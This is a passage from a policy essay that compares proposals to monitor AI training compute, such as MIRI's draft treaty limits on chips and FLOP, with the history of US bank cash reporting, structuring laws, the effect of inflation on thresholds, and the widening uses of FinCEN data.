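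A second set of rules covers hardware. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it and put it under monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The limit would affect universities and start-ups, but very few private individuals. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

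The limits on training could reach individuals more easily. Buying 16 H100s costs $500,000, but renting enough computing power for 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, which is also the amount above which a US bank must report cash. Scher and colleagues think hobbyists would not exceed that training limit by accident. But an amateur who wanted to exceed it would first have to submit the code and training data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.

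The data may also concern people who have nothing to do with AI. If a hospital trained a model of this size on patient records, inspectors could ask to see those records. As a safeguard, the draft would require supervision and a log of each inspector's access, and would ban inspectors from taking data away.

### Why the limits are so low

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only learn a model's abilities after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. It settled for limiting the number of computing operations used in training (FLOP), which a government can do in advance, but nobody knows how many it would take to train a superintelligence. Researchers can predict how a model's errors will fall as they use more FLOP to train it, but they cannot reliably tell which abilities fewer errors will bring. Their predictions also assume that algorithms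 and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

MIRI did not think even the leading models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the ban slightly below the training compute of some of that year's better models. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also chose this level partly because it expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than in 2025.

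The limit of 16 chips follows from the ban on large training runs. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, but a cluster of 16 would need two years. Scher and colleagues did not set the limit lower because smaller clusters are harder to find, but they say it might have to fall to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version for readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is already twice the number the book called clearly safe.

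Uncertainty about where the danger begins could justify almost any limit, including eight or four chips instead of 16. The treaty does contain a political check. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Both countries would also have to agree to relax the limits, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength of the design.

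### Looking below the limit

Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips. To find smaller ones, Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and dealers, interview the technicians who build data centres, and protect informants. Police might pose as buyers or sellers of chips to catch smugglers. The plan allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, but MIRI admits that governments probably couldn't monitor clusters of 16 reliably.

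The treaty has its own ban on structuring, under which owners could not split up a cluster to get under the limit or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. As in banking, enforcing such a ban means looking at people below the threshold. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power, in case a buyer was assembling a secret cluster. Scher and colleagues considered requiring all such chips to be registered but decided against it, so someone who bought two H100s would not have to register them. The purchase could still appear in records that officials examined.

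### Acting before the chips spread

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them even if it were right to try. They accept much of Togelius's claim that effective control would extend to personal computers, but hope to prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms.

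In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers what they might do if developers learned to split dangerous training runs among small clusters. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lower the limit on cluster size, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious data transfers. Providers would presumably have to screen the traffic of many customers who had never trained a model, and Barnett thinks a competent adversary might still avoid detection.

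He thinks regulating AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Falling costs might therefore end this kind of oversight before it covered every home computer, although a government could do a good deal of monitoring before it gave up.

A dangerous model would be harder to control once it existed. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would need to monitor small clusters and what people did with them. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone.

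Barnett's answer is to act early, while most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments could record where chips are now, require new ones to report their location, and prepare for a later halt without imposing one. If they wait, the chips will spread, and nobody can undo a discovery that makes training cheaper. He also opposes waiting for clearer evidence because, he says, no one can identify the point of no return in advance.

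Barnett is probably right that recording a chip at the factory is cheaper and less intrusive than searching for it years later. That matters only to a government that may want strict control one day. Barnett recommends early tracking because it makes such control cheaper to introduce. For anyone who fears that oversight will widen, that is a drawback, as it is with the simple street cameras in Volokh's example.

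He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud providers instead, which would affect small users immediately. The change would resemble moving people from cash to bank accounts, because renting creates an account and a billing history, while someone who owns a chip can use it without telling anyone.

### Specialised chips and ordinary computers

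Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) replies to fears of surveillance. It defends Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, but nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Alexander points out that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one.

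Ordinary devices are also a poor substitute. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could link together in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

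This is a good reply to the fear that chip rules would cover laptops from the start. It is weaker in the long term, because the estimate is for a model the size of today's leading ones. If a dangerous model needed a hundredth of the computation, one device in every 1,000 to 2,000 would be enough.

Alexander compares the plan to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. But he also mentions that pharmacies enter each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult, so rules for a few factories came with records on individual customers. He adds that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich, and finds it odd to accept this but object to rules about data centres. The bank comparison makes the chip rules look mild, but it will not reassure anyone who worries that those rules would expand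 as the bank rules did.

In online debates, other supporters of a halt argue that if governments stopped research into better algorithms, they would have decades to prepare for dangerous consumer hardware. In that time they could develop chips that block dangerous programs without revealing what else the owner does. A simpler option is to make powerful chips run only programs with an approved digital signature, as iPhones and games consoles already do. Critics reply that phone buyers can choose a less restricted computer instead, but the law would give owners of powerful chips no such choice. Requiring signatures would involve less monitoring of owners, but whoever approved the signatures would decide what people could run.

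### Watching researchers instead of chips

These arguments rely heavily on restricting research. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, governments would ban or monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted unless it also advanced general capabilities.

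Checking compliance would mean monitoring people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were now working in neighbouring fields, and track where they were employed. They could also place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. Bank reporting has no close equivalent, because banks report customers for what they do with money, and no one monitors people for understanding how money laundering works.

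This doesn't quite fit any of the four kinds of widening described earlier. The limit on chips could stay at 16 H100s while officials learned more and more about researchers. In effect, the treaty would protect computer owners' privacy by reducing researchers' privacy.

The number of people affected would depend on how broadly governments applied the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of the field. The treaty's technical body could extend the list of restricted subjects, for example to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. That possibility would give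 officials a reason to watch more people. Some supporters of a halt think lone researchers would make no real progress soon without large-scale investment. If they are right, governments could concentrate on companies and leave most individuals alone.

Such restrictions have some precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear weapons information secret by default, even when private citizens produced it, though no court has settled whether this is constitutional. After the Cold War, an international centre used a gentler way of keeping track of experts by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

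Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. They also argue that uncontrolled development is the greater threat to freedom because it could let between one and ten people control superintelligence. Whether this argument justifies the treaty depends mostly on how likely one thinks superintelligence is.

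Barnett warns that the restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research that people now do, as AI companies intend. Governments would then have to monitor what people used existing models for. Officials would learn much more about individuals this way than by counting their chips.

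## How evasion and inflation widened bank reporting in the United States

The fear that compute oversight would reach individuals rests on the claim that authorities widen a rule when people evade it. American bank reporting did widen after 1970, but Congress and the Treasury changed the rules for several reasons, and inflation widened their reach even when the rules stayed the same. The precedent supports the fear only to the extent that evasion caused the widening.

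### The 1970 Act and the $10,000 line

American banks reported large cash transactions to the Treasury well before 1970. Regulations from the 1940s covered transactions of $10,000 or more in notes of any size, and of $1,000 or more in notes of $50 and above. In 1952 the Treasury raised the $1,000 threshold to $2,500 and applied it only to notes of $100 and above. These details come from a footnote in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the 1974 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act.

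Congress wanted fuller reports, but it focused much of its attention on Switzerland. In 1968 Wright Patman, who chaired the House banking committee, held a hearing on Americans who used secret foreign accounts to evade tax and hide fraud. Robert Morgenthau, a federal prosecutor, testified that such accounts were an increasingly common way of breaking American law, although the Cato Institute points out that he gave no figures. Congress also worried that some large banks had stopped photographing cheques, because investigators used the photographs as evidence. The tax agency's staff manual, *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (IRS, 2025), mentions another reason: reports of people carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks.

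All of these people were hiding money from tax inspectors or the police. Tax evasion helped to produce the Act, but evasion of a reporting rule did not. Nobody in these accounts justified the Act by saying that customers were splitting deposits to stay below the old thresholds.

Patman's opponents objected that the bill invaded customers' privacy and gave the Treasury too much power. The bill did leave most of the details to the Treasury, including how large a domestic cash transaction had to be before banks had to report it. In 1972 the Treasury set a single threshold of more than $10,000. For people who dealt in $100 notes, this was more lenient than the old threshold of $2,500.

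The Treasury soon narrowed another part of the rules. Its first regulations, in April 1972, required banks to copy every cheque. A task force consulted banks and government agencies, and concluded that investigators could manage with copies of cheques for more than $100. An official estimated that this would exempt 90% of personal cheques. The change took effect in January 1973, while a lawsuit against the Act was under way.

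### Why the courts allowed it

A bank, a bankers' association, the American Civil Liberties Union and several depositors had sued in June 1972. A panel of three federal judges struck down the domestic reporting provisions, with one dissenting. The majority reasoned that the Act let the Treasury demand details of almost any transaction, including personal cheques, and that officials could therefore use it to expose all of a customer's financial affairs.

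The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Act had no effect until the Treasury issued regulations, so the lower court should have considered what the Treasury required. The regulations required reports only on "abnormally large transactions in currency", and the banks already had most of the information. The Court would not hear the depositors' own complaint about these reports, because none had claimed to make cash transactions of more than $10,000.

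Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned, in an opinion Justice Harry Blackmun joined, that a significant extension of the reporting duties would raise difficult constitutional questions. He wrote that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. He was especially concerned that officials could see the reports without going to a judge.

Two years later Powell wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976). After a fire in a Georgia warehouse that Mitch Miller rented, firemen and sheriff's officers found a distillery and untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents subpoenaed his two banks, which let them copy his cheques and other records without telling him. Miller argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that the records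 belonged to the banks, and that anyone who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that it will pass them on to the government.

Powell quoted his own earlier warning in a footnote but said it did not apply, because the agents had used narrow subpoenas instead of making a sweeping inquiry. So neither case settled how much reporting would be too much.

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally required the government to tell people when it sought their bank records, and allowed them to challenge the request. But the law has 20 exceptions, according to the Cato Institute, which campaigns against the reporting system. One of them covers the routine reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act, so the law did not limit those reports.

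### From an ignored rule to a crime of splitting

Most banks ignored the reporting duty until the Bank of Boston penalty of 1985, so customers had little reason to split deposits to avoid a report. Stricter enforcement then gave many more people a reason to do so.

Some people had already begun splitting cash transactions to avoid bank reports. In *United States v. Tobon-Builes*, a 1983 appeals court decision, prosecutors accused a man of turning about $185,200 in cash into some 21 cashier's cheques, which a bank issues against its own funds. Each was for less than $10,000, and he used several names, some of them false. The court allowed prosecutors to charge him under a general law against concealing facts from the government. But according to *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, several other appeals courts did not consider it a crime to split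 transactions, which hampered cases against people who laundered drug money.

Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986. A Senate committee gave the example of someone with $18,000 in cash who buys two $9,000 cashier's cheques at different banks, or on different days, to avoid triggering a report. The same law made money laundering a separate federal crime and required banks to set up procedures for complying with the reporting rules.

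The Treasury followed in 1987 with rules that make banks add up a person's cash transactions for the day, including those at different branches. The Treasury meant these rules to catch structuring, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

The reporting threshold stayed at $10,000, but some banks began to record much smaller transactions. A bank cannot add up a person's deposits unless it knows who made them, and the person at the counter may be a customer's employee or relative. GAO interviewed 13 banks and other deposit-taking institutions. One large bank collected the details of anyone who brought in $500 or more in cash, because it believed the rules required this, and said that much of the information never led to a report. Another representative said many banks collected these details for every transaction. Three large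 banks read the same rules differently and collected no such details below $10,000.

This is the clearest American example of evasion bringing small transactions under observation. Customers split their deposits, the Treasury told banks to look for split deposits, and at least one bank now takes depositors' names at a twentieth of the official threshold. The government does not automatically receive this information, and it does not clearly require banks to take names at such low amounts. FinCEN lets a bank leave depositors' names out of its reports in some cases when every transaction was below $10,000 and the bank had not identified the people who made them. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify the rules.

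### A gambler with $100,000

The structuring law also caught people who were not laundering money. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report the payment. The casino could accept a cashier's cheque without a report, so it provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks.

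Ratzlaf and his wife bought cheques for $9,500 each. When a bank told them that buying one each would require a report, they cancelled the purchase. He paid off $76,000 of the debt in this way. Prosecutors did not claim that the cash came from crime, but a jury convicted him of structuring and he received a prison sentence.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The statute punished only people who broke the law "willfully". Ratzlaf knew that banks had to report large cash transactions, and he had split his to avoid a report. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that the prosecution also had to prove he knew that splitting them was illegal.

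Ginsburg reasoned that people may split deposits for fairly innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she fears that a report would lead to a tax audit. Others might worry about burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The government's lawyers accepted that, on their reading of the law, the shopkeeper could face prosecution. Ginsburg also noted that the Treasury had proposed making banks tell customers about the offence but dropped the idea in 1989.

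Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions and has deliberately kept information from the government. He pointed out that Congress had created the offence to stop "rampant evasion", and nearly every appeals court that had considered the question agreed with his reading.

After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had usually not looked for evidence that the suspect knew about the structuring law. The ruling also applied to past cases, and people already convicted began asking the courts to overturn their convictions. Congress then removed the word "willfully" from the offence, effective 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision.

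Prosecutors now need to prove only that a person split a transaction to avoid a report. Ginsburg's shopkeeper would be guilty today unless her bank was exempt from reporting her deposits. Someone who deposited the same sums without knowing about the reports would still be innocent.

### More businesses and smaller amounts

In 1988 Congress brought car dealers and businesses that handle property sales under the existing duty to report large cash payments. It also introduced the $3,000 identity rule for cash purchases of money orders, cashier's cheques and similar instruments. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* lists both changes but gives no reasons for them.

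The identity rule was probably a response to the use of cashier's cheques to avoid reports, as Ratzlaf and the defendant in *Tobon-Builes* had both done. To stay under the rule's threshold with cheques of $2,900 each, Ratzlaf would have needed 27 instead of eight. Of all the changes, this one comes closest to lowering a threshold in response to evasion, but it only required banks to identify the buyer and keep a record. The threshold for reporting to the government stayed at $10,000.

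A drug dealer who buys a car with cash doesn't need a bank, so the extension to car dealers was probably aimed at people who avoided banks rather than those who kept their transactions below the threshold. It covered new kinds of business, but the same large sums.

During the 1990s Congress passed further laws on money laundering through businesses other than banks, such as cheque cashers and firms that transfer money. These businesses had to register with the Treasury, which had little other way to locate them. FinCEN extended the rules to card clubs in 1998. The current regulations exclude some very small operators. Cheque cashers and sellers of money orders are covered only if they handle more than $1,000 for one person in a day. Individuals who occasionally transfer money without making a profit are exempt, because FinCEN did not want to regulate someone doing a favour for a friend. That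 exemption spares those individuals from filing reports, but businesses that are covered may still have to report on their individual customers.

The suspicious activity report, which Congress authorised in 1992 and regulators introduced in 1996, was a larger change. Before then, banks reported suspected crimes on criminal referral forms. Most of the new reports had a $5,000 minimum, half the threshold for cash reports. The 1992 law also barred banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports.

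Evasion partly explains why bank reporting widened. The rules on reporting suspicious transactions specifically covered transactions that customers had split to avoid a cash report. But they also covered many other suspected crimes, and would have been useful to investigators even if nobody had split a deposit. GAO found that the Treasury made only minimal changes to the older duty to report cash transactions, even once banks were reporting suspicious transactions directly, although Congress did order some exemptions in 1994.

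Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001 for a different reason, mainly to stop the financing of terrorism after the September 11 attacks. The Act strengthened identity checks on customers and required anti-money-laundering programmes throughout the financial industry. Banks had been recording the identity of new account holders since 1972, but regulators now issued detailed rules on how to verify it.

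The Act also allowed new uses of existing records. Tax law already required shops and other non-financial businesses to report cash payments of more than $10,000, but it restricted who could see the reports. Congress now required the same reports under the Bank Secrecy Act as well. According to the IRS manual, a primary purpose was to free the information from those restrictions. As in Volokh's example of the street cameras, a customer who paid cash for a boat appeared in the same report as before, but more officials could now use it.

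### How inflation lowered the threshold

Neither Congress nor the Treasury has ever lowered the $10,000 threshold, but inflation has greatly reduced its real value. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Prices therefore rose by roughly 4% a year, fast enough to halve the real value of a fixed threshold every 18 years.

Adding three more years of inflation at an assumed 3% gives an estimate for 2026:

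**$72,880 × 1.03³ ≈ $79,600**

Tyfone, which sells banking software, also puts the figure at around $80,000, so the threshold is worth about an eighth of what it was. Without inflation, the Treasury would have had to lower it from $10,000 to $1,250 to produce the same effect.

In the early 1970s, $10,000 was more than a typical household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*. When the center made the comparison more than four decades later, a typical family earned that much by the middle of March. Most people are paid electronically, so their wages never appear in a cash report. But the cash from a used-car sale or a few days' business at a busy restaurant can now exceed the $10,000 reporting threshold, which once applied to very unusual sums.

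GAO estimates that if the threshold had risen with prices, banks and other businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer currency transaction reports in every year since 2014. The Cato Institute counts about 20.6 million of these reports in 2022. By GAO's estimate, adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 18 million of them.

Many of the reports concern businesses with a steady cash income. About 167 million reports were filed between 2014 and 2023. By GAO's count, about 60% named at least one business, which leaves some 67 million that named only individuals.

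The Treasury could have prevented this by raising the threshold, which it had set by regulation. Congress ordered a review of the threshold in a law that took effect in January 2021, but FinCEN missed the January 2022 deadline. FinCEN later agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the threshold, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. A bill that reached the U.S. Senate (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A $30,000 threshold would still be worth less than half as much as the threshold was in 1972. Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might raise the reporting thresholds, although a rule they had already proposed did not do so.

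Lowering a threshold openly is harder than letting inflation lower it. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. They withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. That cut would have been only somewhat larger, in proportion, than the one inflation has made to the cash threshold since 1972. But officials had to propose it publicly, which gave opponents a chance to fight it.

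Inflation also weakened the limit that the Supreme Court had relied on in 1974. The Court approved reports on abnormally large transactions, and Justice Powell warned against a significant extension of the regulations. The $10,000 rule now covers transactions that are much less unusual, but the Treasury never had to issue a new regulation that depositors could challenge as an extension. A depositor today could more easily show that the rule affected her, but she would still have to overcome the decision in *Miller* that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records.

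### Reports on deposits below $10,000

Financial firms may still report a customer whose transactions stay below $10,000. They filed about 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, and the Cato Institute says transactions close to that threshold were the second most common reason. Anthony (2026) told a House committee that transactions below the threshold were still among the most common reasons. Reports that mentioned terrorism made up only 0.013% of the total.

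The Cato Institute complains that a bank can report people both for crossing the threshold and for staying below it. That is true, although the bank needs some reason besides the amount to suspect a customer who stays below it. The figures count suspected cases, so they don't show how many of these customers were actually structuring.

The effects of evasion and inflation reinforce each other. A deposit of $9,500 in 1972 was worth about $76,000 in today's money, and few ordinary people had that much cash. Banks looking for structuring now have to examine amounts that someone might receive for a used car or save for a wedding. More people also have a reason to split a deposit, if only because they dislike the paperwork. If the Treasury had raised the threshold in line with prices, banks would be looking for structuring mainly among people with tens of thousands of dollars in cash.

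### Which cause drove which change

| Date | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–72 | Bank Secrecy Act and the $10,000 threshold | Neither: tax evasion, secret foreign accounts and other crime |
| 1986 | Structuring becomes a crime | Evasion |
| 1987 | Banks must add together a person's cash transactions | Evasion |
| 1988 | Identity checks on cash purchases of cheques and money orders from $3,000 | Probably evasion |
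| 1988 | Car dealers and property closings | Probably evasion, by people who avoided banks |
| 1992–96 | Suspicious activity reports | Partly evasion |
| 1994 | Structuring no longer requires knowledge that it is illegal | Evasion, after the *Ratzlaf* decision |
| 2001 | Stricter identity checks and wider compliance programmes | Neither: terrorism |
| Since 1972 | The $10,000 threshold covers smaller real amounts | Inflation |

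Evasion drove more of the changes in the law than any other cause, so critics who expect evasion to widen compute oversight have a real precedent. Congress and the Treasury responded by punishing people who split transactions to stay below the reporting threshold, making banks add transactions together, and setting lower thresholds for particular purchases and for suspicious activity. These measures gave banks reasons to watch small transactions. The main threshold, for automatic reports, stayed the same and did not keep falling, as critics would predict from the simplest version of their argument.

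Adjusting the threshold for inflation each year would have prevented at least nine in ten of the recent automatic reports. It would not have prevented the structuring law, the $3,000 identity rule or the practice of taking names at $500, which all began because people were trying to avoid a report.

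## How the purpose of financial reporting grew from tax and drugs to terrorism and sanctions

In 1970 Congress wanted bank records mainly to catch tax evaders, organised criminals and Americans with secret foreign accounts. Officials now also use them against terrorist groups, foreign weapons programmes and businesses that employ immigrants who lack permission to work.

### A purpose broad enough for any crime

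Congress never limited the Bank Secrecy Act to particular crimes. The Act's findings describe certain business records as highly useful in "criminal, tax, and regulatory investigations and proceedings" (OpenJurist, *12 USC 1951*), and the word "criminal" covers any crime.

When drug money became the main concern in the 1980s, Congress therefore did not have to rewrite the purpose. It put the structuring offence and the $3,000 identity rule into two anti-drug laws, and investigators could look for dealers in reports that banks already filed for other reasons. The 1986 money-laundering offence applies only to money from listed crimes. The list included fraud and bribery from the start, and Congress has lengthened it several times.

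Congress amended the law in October 2001, as part of the Patriot Act, to cover intelligence work, because an intelligence officer may be following someone whom nobody suspects of a crime. The wording in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) adds intelligence and counter-intelligence work "to protect against international terrorism". The Patriot Act also amended the section on sharing reports to cover requests from intelligence agencies.

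A January 2021 law widened the purpose again. The current text, *§5311. Declaration of purpose*, omits the word "international", so the clause now covers domestic terrorism too. It also refers to tracking money intended for crime or terrorism, as well as money that came from crime. Money laundering starts with illegal income, but a terrorist may pay for an attack out of wages or a bank loan, so a bank that looks for such plans has to examine ordinary customers' lawful money.

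### How sanctions came to share the customer's file

The Treasury also enforces sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which dates from 1950. Sanctions law blocks transactions, whereas reporting law mostly requires a record of them. If a bank receives $50 for someone on OFAC's main list, it must freeze the money and tell OFAC, usually within ten business days. It can owe a penalty even if it did not recognise the name. A bank that reports a suspicious payment to FinCEN may usually let it go through.

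Both tasks depend on knowing who the customer is, so banks use one file for both. For example, when an importer of machine parts opens a company account, FinCEN's rules require the bank to record the company's details and the name and birth date of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. Software checks those names against OFAC's list, and checks them again when the list changes.

OFAC also treats a company as blocked if listed people together own half of it or more. The bank can't apply that rule without knowing the owners, and since 2018 the reporting rules have required it to identify those with a stake of at least 25%. But if three listed people each owned 20% of the importer, OFAC would treat it as blocked even though the reporting rules wouldn't require the bank to identify any of them as owners.

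Once a bank has this file, a new sanctions programme costs it little. In 2005 President George W. Bush let officials freeze the property of people who help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Banks could check for these people with the software they already used to find drug traffickers and terrorists.

Reports help when the sanctions list is out of date. A weapons buyer's new company won't be on the list yet, but a bank can still report the company's payments as suspicious, and officials can use the report to decide whom to add. In June 2025 FinCEN published an advisory for banks on Iranian oil smuggling, shadow banking and weapons procurement, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

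The Patriot Act added something close to a sanction to the Bank Secrecy Act by letting the Treasury impose "special measures" on foreign institutions that it considers a serious money-laundering concern. In October 2025 FinCEN used this power to cut the Huione Group, based in Cambodia, off from the American financial system. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress that the group had laundered at least $4 billion and that FinCEN had since acted against its successors (*Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*, 2026).

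### Adding a purpose without adding a report

Officials can extend financial reporting to a new purpose either by letting another agency search the reports or by telling banks that another pattern of transactions is suspicious. Neither change requires a lower reporting threshold or a new form.

In August 2023 FinCEN warned banks about builders who pay workers off the books to avoid payroll taxes and insurance premiums. In May 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (Federal Register, 2026), directing the Treasury to issue another warning, about people without permission to work and their employers. It was to cover repeated small cash withdrawals that follow a payroll cycle, such as a building subcontractor withdrawing $8,000 every Friday.

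FinCEN (2026) and three bank regulators published the warning on 5 June. The subcontractor's withdrawals are the same as in 2023, but the bank now has another reason to find them suspicious. FinCEN also asked banks to include a specific key term in any report on the subject, which makes these reports easy to find among the millions of others.

FinCEN issued 12 of these warnings (alerts, advisories, notices and trend analyses) in the year to September 2025, on subjects from sexual blackmail and deepfake fraud to the finances of Islamic State. None needed a vote in Congress, because banks already had a general duty to report suspected crime.

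### Who can search the reports

The section reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 USC 5319* requires the Treasury to share a report when the head of an agency requests it for a purpose consistent with the Act. Another provision, in the US Code on GovInfo, the government's website for official documents, requires FinCEN to run a "government-wide data access service". FinCEN must also analyse the data and point out possible crimes to federal, state, local and foreign police.

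To get regular access, an agency writes to FinCEN and explains its need. If FinCEN agrees, the two sign a memorandum on the terms of use. A coordinator at the agency then decides which employees can log in, and they can search without a judge's approval.

| Route to the information | Who uses it | Use in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's own search tool | 464 federal, state and local agencies | 2.52 million searches |
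| Data inside an agency's own systems | Certain federal agencies | 61.38 million searches |
| Requests that FinCEN sends to banks | 114 law enforcement agencies | 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects |
| Requests from FinCEN's foreign counterparts | Members of a network of 182 financial intelligence units | 1,131 requests, of which FinCEN answered 1,115 |

FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* reports that 432 agencies had access to the search tool, and the number rose the following year. But the tool accounts for only 4% of searches. Criminal investigators at the tax agency alone ran more than 3.9 million searches in 2025. All the agencies together ran fewer than that through the tool, so at least 1.4 million of the investigators' searches must have gone through the tax agency's own systems. FinCEN's review does not identify which agencies ran the 60 million searches made outside the tool.

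FinCEN has far less control over the copies of its data that it gives to other agencies. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that in 2019 FinCEN gave entire copies to 11 agencies, giving about 35,000 users access, compared with about 14,000 outside users who had direct access. FinCEN began signing agreements for these copies in 2005, but the auditors found no record of why it offered them or how it judged each agency's request. FinCEN's policy required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years, but it had not done so.

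The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, received copies of reports for more than ten years without a written agreement, until FinCEN ended that access in 2022. In 2019, other agencies were still using reports under 32 agreements signed before 2001, when the Act's purpose did not yet include intelligence work.

The public could not have learned much of this from FinCEN's privacy notice. The notice did not clearly mention the copies, and FinCEN had not republished it since 2014. It allows FinCEN to share records with authorised agencies that enforce or implement "a statute, rule, regulation, order, or policy", when the records are relevant to their responsibilities. An agency could qualify by carrying out a policy that Congress never voted on. FinCEN also promised in the notice that its staff would review each record whenever someone retrieved it. Staff did not do these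 reviews, and FinCEN employees told the auditors that they planned to delete the promise.

FinCEN accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. It said it had renewed more than 70% of its agreements, was rewriting the notice and would reassess agencies with copies every five years. The auditors had not checked these changes when they published their findings in February 2026.

### Are fraud and immigration new purposes?

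Critics say the purpose of financial reporting has steadily widened. In *Testimony Before the United States House Committee on Financial Services*, Anthony (2026) called this "a history of ever-moving goalposts", from tax evasion to drugs and then terrorism, and said the focus now seemed to be turning towards fraud and immigration. He testified on 21 May 2026, two days after President Trump signed the order on unauthorised workers.

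Anthony's argument is weaker on fraud. Gacki told the same subcommittee in July that fraud had "long been a focus" for FinCEN, which has run a programme to recover stolen money for victims of online fraud since 2015. FinCEN listed fraud among its national priorities in 2021, and Congress added fraud risks to the Act's purpose the same year. Even the 1968 hearings were partly about people who used foreign accounts to hide fraud. The emphasis on government benefits is newer. FinCEN now supports a White House task force on fraud against healthcare and other public programmes, and trains officials to use bank reports in their investigations.

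On immigration, the record mostly supports him. In November 2025, FinCEN issued an alert about money that "illegal aliens" send across borders. In its June 2026 advisory, it said it aimed to prevent such people from exploiting the financial system, and linked the work to the government's deportation campaign. In its press release, the Treasury Department encouraged banks and the public to send tips about employers directly to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, in addition to filing suspicious activity reports.

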